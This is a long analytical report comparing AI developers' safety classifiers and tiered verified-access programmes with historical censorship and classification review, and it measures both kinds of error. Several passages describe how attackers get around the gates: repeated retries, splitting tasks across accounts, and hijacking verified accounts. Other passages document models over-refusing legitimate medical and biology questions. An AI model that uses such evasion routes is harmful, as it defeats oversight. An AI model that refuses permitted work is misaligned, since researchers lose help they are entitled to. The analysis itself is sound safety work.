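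But the uplift rule is very hard to apply. A classifier cannot determine from a request to search code for flaws which flaws are there, let alone whether a competitor's model would find them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a simpler division by task. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities, but the system still sends requests for exploits, penetration tests and scans of compiled programs to one of the Opus models.

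### Access that depends on who is asking

Unlike a book, a chatbot's answer goes to a single account, so the developer can find out who is asking. Developers should refuse to write ransomware for anyone and can help anyone fix a known software flaw, so identity matters most for requests between these extremes. In July 2025, OpenAI was planning to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking requests about weaponisation for everyone.

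Since October 2026 Anthropic has sorted verified security workers into three tiers, which the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
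| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An independent researcher who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, has to document the company's security programme and show that the testers are competent, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

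Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent in every tier, even for approved users. Members can work only on their own organisation's systems, or on independent bug hunting, unless they get separate approval to serve customers. The tiers loosen only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about growing viruses is subject to the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

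Anthropic turns organisations down for different reasons than a government would. In the earlier October version of its help page, it mentioned the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and promised to be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A government that restricts information for national security would usually put those customers first.

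OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that it began in May 2026 and gained two tiers, Blue and Red, that August. As OpenAI describes them, Blue makes several general models refuse less defensive work, and individuals can apply if they have a physical security key. Red is for organisations and adds offensive testing and specialised cybersecurity models. Even approved users have the standard safeguards until the looser ones are turned on, and OpenAI warns that their requests may still be refused, delayed or switched to a fallback model.

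In OpenAI's tests, moving up a tier from standard safeguards to Blue access raised the share of proof-of-concept exploit tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows a vulnerability is usable. On a separate test of arbitrary hacking requests, Astra with Blue access fully completed only 3.5%, which suggests that Blue loosens the safeguards mainly for the work it is meant to allow. For now, however, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards when Blue members use Astra and reserves the looser ones for Red.

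OpenAI also restricts accounts that it assesses as higher-risk. Under a stricter boundary announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses these accounts most of the dual-use hacking help that other users can get. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together can count against an account, but a busy defender could easily produce the same pattern, and OpenAI concedes that judging whole accounts is "a coarse tool". OpenAI may also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, which amounts to checking identity once the questions reach the grey zone.

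Anthropic goes further and offers one model under two names. It began doing this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some of the safeguards lifted. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users can get access to Mythos 5.2 through the company's verification programmes, one for security work and one for the life sciences.

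This arrangement depends heavily on checking identity properly. Someone who takes over a verified account doesn't need a special prompt to get past the stricter classifiers, because the system already applies the looser ones to that account. OpenAI plans for the threat of compromised trusted accounts, and both companies require some or all verified users to sign in with credentials that are hard to steal.

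### Where the comparison with manuscripts breaks down

American defence agencies imposed 356 patent secrecy orders in all of 2024. At the rates from Anthropic's December trial, a chatbot that handled ten million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them and send 550,000 to the closer check. No staff could read that many, so people can review only a small sample or the most worrying accounts. Volume also makes the AI gate's task harder because a mistake that happens once in a million exchanges happens ten times a day. The one advantage of volume is that a developer that keeps its traffic can test a new setting on thousands of past exchanges before using it. No censor's office ever had such a large collection of comparable cases.

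AI developers also have less time than manuscript reviewers. The CIA's board may spend months on a manuscript, but a chatbot user expects a reply in seconds. Classifiers often have to judge an answer when it is only half written, with no way to get a second opinion or find out what the user is working on, so accuracy is harder to achieve. A wrong block usually does less harm to the user than a long review does to an author, since a student can reword a question within a minute. Long tasks are an exception, and OpenAI warns that its checks may stop legitimate work by an agent (a model that carries out a job by itself) after it has been running for an extended period.

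Gating is probably easier when an answer goes to one reader instead of the whole public. Ford already knew everything in his manuscript, whereas an AI gate withholds an answer from a person who presumably doesn't have it yet. An answer released by mistake goes to one account. OpenAI says it is less concerned about any single answer slipping past one of its defences, because it expects that somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Tailoring is also a danger, because a chatbot can tell readers why their own experiment failed and a published paper can't, so one answer may help its reader more than a paper would. But the developer can watch what that reader asks next and step in, which a journal can't do.

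Retries are the difference that hurts the AI gate most. An author who sends a rejected manuscript back faces a board that remembers it, while a chatbot user can try new wording all afternoon. Suppose a gate misses 1% of an attacker's attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the developer bans the account after three blocks, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. But a new account gives the attacker three more tries. Attackers also learn from their failures, and can split a task into innocent-looking parts across several sessions or accounts. In one of its tests, OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts by counting a defence as successful only if it holds against every attempt the attacker is allowed.

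Real gates can do much better than the hypothetical 1%. In Anthropic's test of its cascade, paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single technique got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Private ownership makes a gate easier to run but limits what it can achieve. A company needs no statute to refuse a request and has no legal deadline for reviewing one. Anthropic can withdraw verified access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But a company controls only its own products, while US nuclear law covers any author and any publisher. OpenAI can ban an account and, in extreme cases, tell the police, but it can't stop the user from putting the same question to another company's model. Unlike an official censor, it may also lose paying customers if its gate blocks too much.

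The last difference is that AI developers can correct mistakes faster. An agency that finds a bad entry in a classification guide has to get officials to agree on a new one, while a developer can change a threshold overnight or retrain a classifier on the cases it got wrong. OpenAI has a team that patches newly discovered jailbreaks, and Anthropic cut the number of times its cybersecurity safeguards interrupt an average coding session by around 60% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

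Quick changes can cause problems. Users who have learned what a model will answer may find that the limits have changed, and fixing one vulnerability can reopen another, so OpenAI runs old attacks against each new model to check that they still fail. Developers also have to rebuild the classifiers that read a model's activations for every release, because the patterns differ between models.

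## How often did human reviewers and older filters get it wrong?

Censors and classification officers have rarely counted their mistakes, whereas AI developers can test a new setting on past traffic. To measure a gate's errors, someone has to review its decisions and judge independently which were right. The agencies that run gates have had little reason to pay for such reviews, and outsiders usually can't do them because the blocked material is secret.

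Researchers or officials counted errors in a few cases, but most counted only false positives or only false negatives. The best measurement of both comes from filtering software for schools and libraries.

### Web filters at three settings

In 2000 Congress made some federal funding for schools and libraries depend on installing pornography filters on computers that minors use. One worry was that teenagers would lose access to medical information, especially about sex. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested this in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (JAMA, 2002). They imitated a teenager's searches, 24 for health information and 6 for pornography, and classified the results themselves as 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and about 1,000 others. They then tried seven filtering products on the sites, each at two or three levels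 of strictness.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

These are averages across the products. Applied to the sites in the search results, they mean that a library moving from the least to the most restrictive setting would block about 21 more pornographic sites and 557 more health sites, or 27 more health sites for each additional pornographic site. The trade-off is worst in the last step, from moderate to most restrictive, which would block about 5 more pornographic sites and 469 more health sites. The ratios depend on the mix of searches, and a library whose users seldom look for pornography would block even more health sites for each additional pornographic site.

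At the stricter settings, the software may have blocked some health sites by design rather than by mistake. The least restrictive setting covered only pornography, so the stricter ones probably covered other subjects too, and a library that chose them may have wanted those subjects blocked. Either way, the choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. At the least restrictive setting, the products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites.

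The errors were also unevenly spread. Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up for some searches on sexuality, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", which is about seven times the average for health sites. *See No Evil* (2002), a summary by KFF, the foundation behind the research, concluded that filters need not significantly impede access to health information if libraries avoid the strictest settings. This is fair for someone looking up diabetes, but less so for a teenager with a question about sex, who may have nobody else to ask in confidence.

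Anyone can look at a website and see whether it is pornography, so the study's researchers could label every site without relying on the filters. They could then count both what the filters missed and what they wrongly blocked, which nobody has managed to do for state secrets.

### Records wrongly withdrawn from the archives

The US National Archives opens old government records to researchers after officials declassify them. From 1999, several agencies re-reviewed the open records for secrets that other officials had released by mistake. The historian Matthew Aid complained that harmless documents were disappearing, and the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, investigated. According to its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006), ten such re-reviews had removed at least 25,315 records.

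The auditors examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They judged 64% of the withdrawals appropriate, 24% clearly inappropriate and 12% questionable. The results varied greatly between re-reviews.

| Re-review | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Clearly inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
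| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, documents a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 24% figure depends on what counts as a mistake and how the re-reviews are weighted. About two-fifths of the clearly inappropriate withdrawals came from the emergency agency, and the auditors counted all 134 of those as wrong on procedure alone. The agency had properly declassified the records in 1994, and the rules in 2002 didn't allow it to reverse that decision, even if some of the records contained secrets. Without these records, the share falls to about 15%. Weighting each re-review by the number of records it withdrew gives about 12%, because the Air Force withdrew by far the most and made relatively few clear mistakes.

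According to the Center for Effective Government's *National Archives Reclassification Revealed* (2006), more than 8,500 records should have stayed on the shelves. The weighted figures suggest about 2,600 clear mistakes and 3,800 doubtful cases, plus an unknown number among the 3,300 or so records from re-reviews that the auditors didn't sample. These estimates are rough because the auditors could get only 27 of the 42 boxes of State Department files they had planned to use, and when an Air Force box was missing, they took the next relevant one on the shelf.

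The CIA deliberately withdrew many records that it knew were harmless. When the agency first reviewed the records it had picked out of the State Department files, it proposed to keep under 1% of them entirely secret, release 68% with cuts and release 32% in full. In the end it withheld all of them, along with about as many unclassified records, because it reasoned that a narrower withdrawal would show which records contained its secrets. The unclassified records served more as camouflage than as a safety margin, since the CIA had no doubts about them. The alternative it had considered was to withhold all 55 boxes.

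Reviewers also made cruder mistakes, withdrawing some papers because they contained the word "intelligence", with no reference to the CIA, as a bad web filter might. Agencies were more likely to withdraw a record wrongly when the supposed secret belonged to another agency. The Air Force, for example, did best on the intelligence sources it had set out to protect and worse on material from the 20 or more other agencies whose secrets it tried to recognise.

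The auditors mostly applied the agencies' own declassification guides, so they could judge a withdrawal correct even if it achieved nothing. Among the records that the CIA withdrew after a researcher put some online, about 45% of those the auditors approved were secret only because the distribution list included a CIA official's name. It was nearly always one of the same two names, one of which the CIA had already declassified elsewhere. The auditors found other withdrawn information in published government histories or the CIA's own public database.

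The Kennedy Library has the best score in the table, but that score depends heavily on who decides what is correct. The auditors approved 98% of the library's withdrawals. By the time of the audit, however, other agencies had ruled on 466 of the 816 records that the library's staff had withdrawn. They returned 423 to the public in whole or in part and kept 43 back entirely. The results differ partly because the auditors were judging roughly whether the staff had good grounds to pull a record, rather than whether to keep it secret. They counted a withdrawal as appropriate if any part of the record still qualified as secret, even if the rest could be released. Agencies can also choose to release records that they could lawfully keep.

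The auditors sampled only withdrawn records, so their results can't show how many secrets the re-reviews missed. The results are also a poor guide to how much government secrecy is unnecessary overall, though people have used them that way. FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as a snapshot of classification across the government. In *ISOO Director's Message* (2006), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which ran the audit, similarly argued that the findings reflected problems with the whole system. They may both be right, but nearly all the sampled records were more than 25 years old, and records that old must meet a stricter test to stay secret. The error rate for newly classified records could be much higher or lower. Officials' estimates of the share of secrets that are unnecessary are opinions, however well informed,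 unless someone has checked a sample.

### Nuclear secrets released by mistake

A longer series of figures exists for the opposite error, opening records that should have stayed closed. A 1998 law requires the Department of Energy to tell Congress when it finds nuclear weapons information in records that other officials have already opened. Its reviewers rechecked records at the National Archives and reported how many pages they examined and how many restricted pages they found.

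By 2006 reviewers had surveyed more than 200 million pages and withdrawn 6,640, or about one in 30,000, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group at George Washington University. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) put the cost of the work at nearly $22 million, or around $3,300 for each page withdrawn.

One in 30,000 is only a lower limit on the error rate of the officials who had opened the records, because the second set of reviewers must have missed some pages too, and nobody checked their work. The rate also varies widely across six reports, running from the Department of Energy's *Fourth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data* (2001) to its *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data* (2007).

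| Department of Energy report | Pages examined | Restricted pages found | Found per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 28 million | 60 | 2 |
| Twelfth | 1.28 million | 574 | 450 |
| Thirteenth | 1.27 million | 175 | 140 |
| Twenty-first | 2.59 million | 9 | 3 |
| Twenty-second | 465,000 | 736 | 1,600 |
| Twenty-fifth | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 300 |

The error rate probably changed by hundreds of times because reviewers searched different files, not because the officials who opened the records became that much more or less careful. In 2001 the department was using surveys to find the files most likely to contain nuclear information, and a search of those files would turn up more of it. This makes it risky to read a trend into the reports. FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) called the error rate in the twenty-first report the smallest the department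 had ever reported. The rate in the fourth report was lower, and the rate in the twenty-second, dated a month after the FAS article, was about 450 times higher than in the twenty-first.

Poor labelling may explain many of the releases, since a reviewer who trusted a document's markings could easily have let it through. Of the 515 documents in the twenty-fifth report, 307 had incorrect markings, such as the wrong level of secrecy or no sign that they contained nuclear data.

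As with the archives audit, the count is based on legal category, not harm. In the twenty-fifth report, 339 of the 1,193 pages contained Restricted Data, such as details of weapon design. The other 854 contained Formerly Restricted Data, the category that had included the stockpile figure officials chose to release in 2010. But old information can still be dangerous. The department argued that designs from the 1950s and 1960s are especially valuable to a country or group trying to build its first bomb, because they are simpler. William Burr of the National Security Archive agreed with retrieving design information, though he questioned whether an adversary would have found it among so many pages. He thought better guidelines would have kept reviewers from impounding documents with little or no sensitive content.

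Even when reviewers correctly identified restricted pages, many harmless ones could be withdrawn with them. The nine pages in the twenty-first report were on microfilm, so the department withdrew seven whole reels. RCFP's *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack* reported that this removed 2,100 pages of non-sensitive material, or more than 230 for each restricted page.

Reviewers argue that a wrong release is permanent, so the gate's designers may have intended a high rate of wrong blocks. Congress wrote a similar preference into law. According to PolicyRisk, agencies must check records page by page for nuclear information before declassifying them, unless an approved plan lists the records as highly unlikely to contain any. The executive order on other secrets is less strict. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the order's drafters accepted that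 some secrets would get out, partly because most do less damage as they age. FAS complained that the nuclear programme seemed to aim for no risk at all, however outdated or harmless the information.

The defence is strong for weapon designs that outsiders have never seen, but weaker for records that have been on open shelves for years, because anyone who wanted a copy could already have made one. Withdrawing a record can also help an adversary by drawing attention to it, as the audit office warned.

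### Three manuscripts in 16,000

Journal editors who screened biology papers for possible misuse found almost nothing to block. In early 2003, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, 32 editors agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Journals of the American Society for Microbiology adopted the guidance. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts that the journals received afterwards, only three went for extra biosecurity review (Rappert 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*).

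The society's journals now search manuscripts automatically for worrying phrases and for the names of organisms and toxins on a federal list. People also work through a set of questions about possible misuse. Flagged papers go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, found that the journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over such concerns, though they had published some with accompanying editorials. Authors may still have made smaller changes after a query.

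Other screeners had similar experiences. Between 2005 and 2008 the publisher of *Nature* flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions and rejected none of them for this reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and rejected both on scientific grounds. During these years the US government was spending billions of extra dollars on biodefence research, much of it presumably on the kinds of experiment the screeners were looking for.

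The low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are very rare, or that screeners don't recognise them. If one manuscript in 10,000 was dangerous, we would expect one or two in the sample, and a careful screener would refer about three. If one in 1,000 was dangerous, there would be about 16, and the journals would have missed at least 13. The published figures fit both possibilities. Rappert noted that many scientific bodies thought practising researchers were largely unaware of how others might misuse their work, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that screeners missed dangerous papers.

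The obvious test would be to take manuscripts that had passed the screen and give them a full security review. But it would be enormous. If one paper in 5,000 was dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 15,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one, since

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^15,000 ≈ 95%

That is nearly as many as the whole sample. A journal that reviews a few hundred submissions and finds nothing still knows very little about how often it misses something.

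### A divided board

The best-known exception to this quiet record came in autumn 2011, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two manuscripts on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each found mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in people. The board recommended publishing the conclusions but leaving out details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never made such a recommendation before. The blog post *ScienceInsider* (Avian Flu Diary, 2012) describes the decision as unanimous.

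Four months later the board met again to consider revised versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

The board had different material to judge when it gave its second answer. Members had revised manuscripts, new evidence on how the virus was evolving in nature, and a classified security briefing. One author had also clarified that the mutated virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. Ferrets that caught it through the air survived, which made the virus much less alarming than one that is both airborne and deadly.

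The divided vote is better evidence of disagreement between experts, because all 18 members had the same text and briefings. They disagreed partly about what the experiments had shown. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near future. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, which they considered "immediately and directly enabling".

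Members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and plan vaccines, and feared that withholding it would damage cooperation with other countries. The dissenters thought publication carried an immediate risk and was unlikely to bring benefits soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

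Two of the 18 members picked at random had a 47% chance of having voted differently on Fouchier's paper, compared with 53% if the vote had been evenly split. The vote on Kawaoka's paper was unanimous, so these votes don't show that biosecurity experts usually disagree. The members would presumably also have voted unanimously on almost everything the microbiology journals received. Expert disagreement is a problem mainly for the few borderline cases, but those are also the ones that are sent to experts for review.

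One of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, thought the way officials had organised the meeting affected the result. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported his complaint that the meeting had been stacked with flu researchers who had an interest in the outcome. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, rejected the charge and said that Osterholm had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

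The board's first recommendation, to redact the papers, would also have worked best if health officials and flu researchers could still see the missing details. The journals had made this a condition of considering redacted versions. By March the government had not found a secure way to share the details, so members who thought they were useful to some people and dangerous to others still had to choose one rule for all readers.

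Later that year the board tried to make future decisions more consistent. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) proposed asking whether a virus could do substantial harm, whether the danger was near-term, whether vaccines and other defences were inadequate, and whether someone could misuse the work with little extra information or skill. But the board conceded that deciding what counted as "substantial" or "near-term" would still rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

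Later events can't easily show which side was right. An epidemic caused by someone using Fouchier's paper would have proved the minority right, but the absence of one doesn't prove the majority right, since there may have been no one both willing and able to misuse the paper.

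## How often do AI gates get it wrong?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error figures for their gates. The figures come from the companies' own tests, and most measure something narrower than an error rate.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the December 2025 trial of Anthropic's two-stage gate, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. The trial was a shadow deployment, which normally means that the classifiers record verdicts without blocking anything. Much of the nearly eightfold difference in refusal rates may come from how strictly the researchers set each system. When they rebuilt the 2025 design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so by that measure the new gate cut refusals by about a third.

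A refusal rate is also not a false positive rate, because it includes correct refusals. With p, r and f again standing for the base rate, the catch rate and the false positive rate,

refusal rate = p·r + (1 − p)·f

If only 10 requests in a million were harmful, nearly all the refusals would be wrong. If half of the refused requests were real attempts to get help with weapons, f would be about 0.025%. The refusal rate is consistent with both cases. Wrong blocks can't exceed 0.05% of traffic, but the refusal rate sets no limit on false negatives, because a gate that never blocks anything has a refusal rate of zero and misses every harmful request.

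The 0.05% figure covers only the classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out the model's own refusals and any blocks by other classifiers, such as those for hacking. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.05% is a share of queries and a session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries, each with a 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 1% of sessions would include at least one block, so the Fable 5 figure isn't necessarily a hundred times worse.

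### Failures under attack

Anthropic measured false negatives by paying people to attack its gates and counting the serious weaknesses they found. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per thousand attempts | Traffic refused |
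|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but it is based on a single discovery. At the 2025 design's rate, we would expect about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The new gate is probably stronger, but the evidence for a nearly fourfold improvement is weak.

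The number of weaknesses found per thousand attempts measures how hard an attack is to find. It doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that get through, because someone who finds a working attack can reuse it. Results also depend on who does the testing. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal attacks against the two-stage version without the probe.

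OpenAI published the precision of its two checks (the share of their flags that are right) and their recall (the share of the target material that they catch). The topic classifier had a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it flagged as biology and sent to the reasoning monitor was about something else. The reasoning monitor, which decides what to block, had a precision of 64.7% and a recall of 83.8%. For every 1,000 dangerous answers in the test set, it caught 838, missed 162 and wrongly flagged about 457 answers that were not dangerous.

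The monitor's precision on real traffic would differ from its precision on these hard cases. Ordinary biology questions should be easier to judge, which would raise precision, but far fewer of them are dangerous, which would lower it. OpenAI said it had favoured recall and that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. It first published these figures for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and repeated them for GPT-5 in August without retesting, because the monitors were the same. For GPT-5.6, it reported more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for jailbreaks that work on many questions, but that figure doesn't show how often the safeguards fail.

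Outsiders also attacked GPT-5 before its release. In a contest run by the company Gray Swan, 28,367 attempts produced 277 reports of successful jailbreaks, or about 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and judged that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were scoring mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute found one attack that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was patching it, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off enough flags to get banned.

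### The rate that specialists meet

An average over all traffic can be very low even if a small group meets wrong blocks all the time. Let R be the overall rate of wrong blocks, u the specialists' share of queries and b their share of the wrong blocks. Then

rate that specialists meet = R × b / u

Suppose that people who work in biology and chemistry make up 1% of users, send 1% of queries and receive 80% of the wrong blocks. Suppose also that every refusal in Anthropic's 0.05% was wrong. A million queries would then include 500 wrong blocks. The specialists would receive 400 of them on 10,000 queries, a rate of 4%, and everybody else would receive 100 on 990,000, or about 0.01%. If the blocks were independent, a specialist who asked 40 questions in a day would have an 80% chance of at least one wrong block.

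Real blocks are unlikely to be independent. A scientist working on anthrax might be blocked often and one studying frogs hardly ever, so the 4% is an average of widely different rates. The result also depends on the size of the group. If the specialists made up only 0.1% of traffic and still received 80% of the wrong blocks, their rate of wrong blocks would be 40%.

The 80% is an assumption, but Anthropic's research gives some reason to expect concentration. An earlier version of the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the probe has more than half the weight in the final system's score.

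### Fable 5 on medical questions

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a test of Fable 5 in July 2026. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) asked the model 6,845 questions from eight standard test sets and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Kind of question | Test set | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
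| Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | RareBench | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| Images of diseased tissue | PathVQA | 171 | 41.5% |
| Conclusions of research abstracts | PubMedQA | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | MedQA | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist board exams | MedXpertQA, text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams with images | MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% |
| X-rays and other scans | VQA-RAD and SLAKE | 429 | 0% |

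Fable 5 refused 28% of the questions overall. On the text questions, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 never refused more than 0.4% of a test set.

The refused exam questions were mostly about basic science. On MedQA, 92% of the refused questions came from Step 1, the preclinical part of the licensing exam, compared with 45% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. Few of the refused questions were hard, since all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

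The pattern was different on RareBench, where each question lists a patient's symptoms and asks for ten likely diagnoses, which is routine work for a specialist in rare diseases. Okonkwo and colleagues' prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system. To check whether this had caused the refusals, they tried a plainer prompt on the 1,115 refused cases, and Fable 5 refused 1,011 again. It refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by inherited metabolic diseases in children, but only 48.8% from one where the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune diseases such as lupus. (The paper gives these as rates for the original prompt, but the refusals they imply total 1,011, the number in the second run.) Of three cases of Marfan syndrome in the same collection, the model answered two and refused one.

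Okonkwo and colleagues compared their results with Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions and offered two explanations. Either the biology classifier was blocking far more than Anthropic had described, or another safeguard that the company had not described was at work. They could not tell which from outside. They were also puzzled that Fable 5 was named in the system's logs for all 1,945 refusals, although Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.8 would answer blocked queries.

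The gap between 28% and 5% is less surprising given that almost every question in the study was about medicine or biology, while most sessions presumably aren't. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, which makes the first explanation more likely. Many of the refusals were therefore intended, but that doesn't explain why the model answered most exam questions or treated similar Marfan cases differently.

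In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. If that cut applied evenly, refusals would fall to under 3% on MedQA and about 15% on RareBench. It probably didn't, since Anthropic expected the biggest change on everyday health and educational questions. The July figures describe the gate at launch.

Other tests of the launch version also found blocks concentrated in a few subjects. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in a general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

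An anonymous, undated web page, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives results for 15 exam questions in each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. With so few questions, the difference between high-school biology and virology could easily be chance. The computer security result seems to contradict Vals AI's, but perhaps Vals AI asked for practical hacking work while the exam questions were about concepts.

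### Measuring both errors at once

Nearly all the questions in these tests were harmless, so a model with no safeguards would have done perfectly. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built a test that also penalises answering dangerous questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. The researchers put each question to 52 models ten times.

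| Model, first run | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | about 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | about 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 98% or more |

The models that refused most of the dangerous questions also refused most of the harmless ones, but the trade-off isn't fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions when SecureBio retested it in July, and its score on the harmless ones changed by at most about two points. Google seems to have added a gate around the model, since nearly all the new refusals came from the surrounding system.

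Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused 23.7% of BioTIER's harmless questions, almost 500 times Anthropic's figure of 0.05%. The two figures describe different models and safeguards, but the choice of questions probably accounts for much of the difference. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to dangerous ones, and most of the wrong refusals by the strictest Claude models were in those themes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes them as errors of judgment on borderline questions, not blanket refusals. This pattern is reassuring for a student learning about photosynthesis, but a vaccine researcher, who works close to dangerous topics every day, would be wrongly refused at a rate much closer to 24% than to 0.05%.

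Whether a refusal is an error can also depend on who is asking. Of the 398 questions that models should refuse, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. Marshall and colleagues think models should answer these for verified scientists, so a refusal that is correct for an anonymous user would be a false positive for a virologist with approved access.

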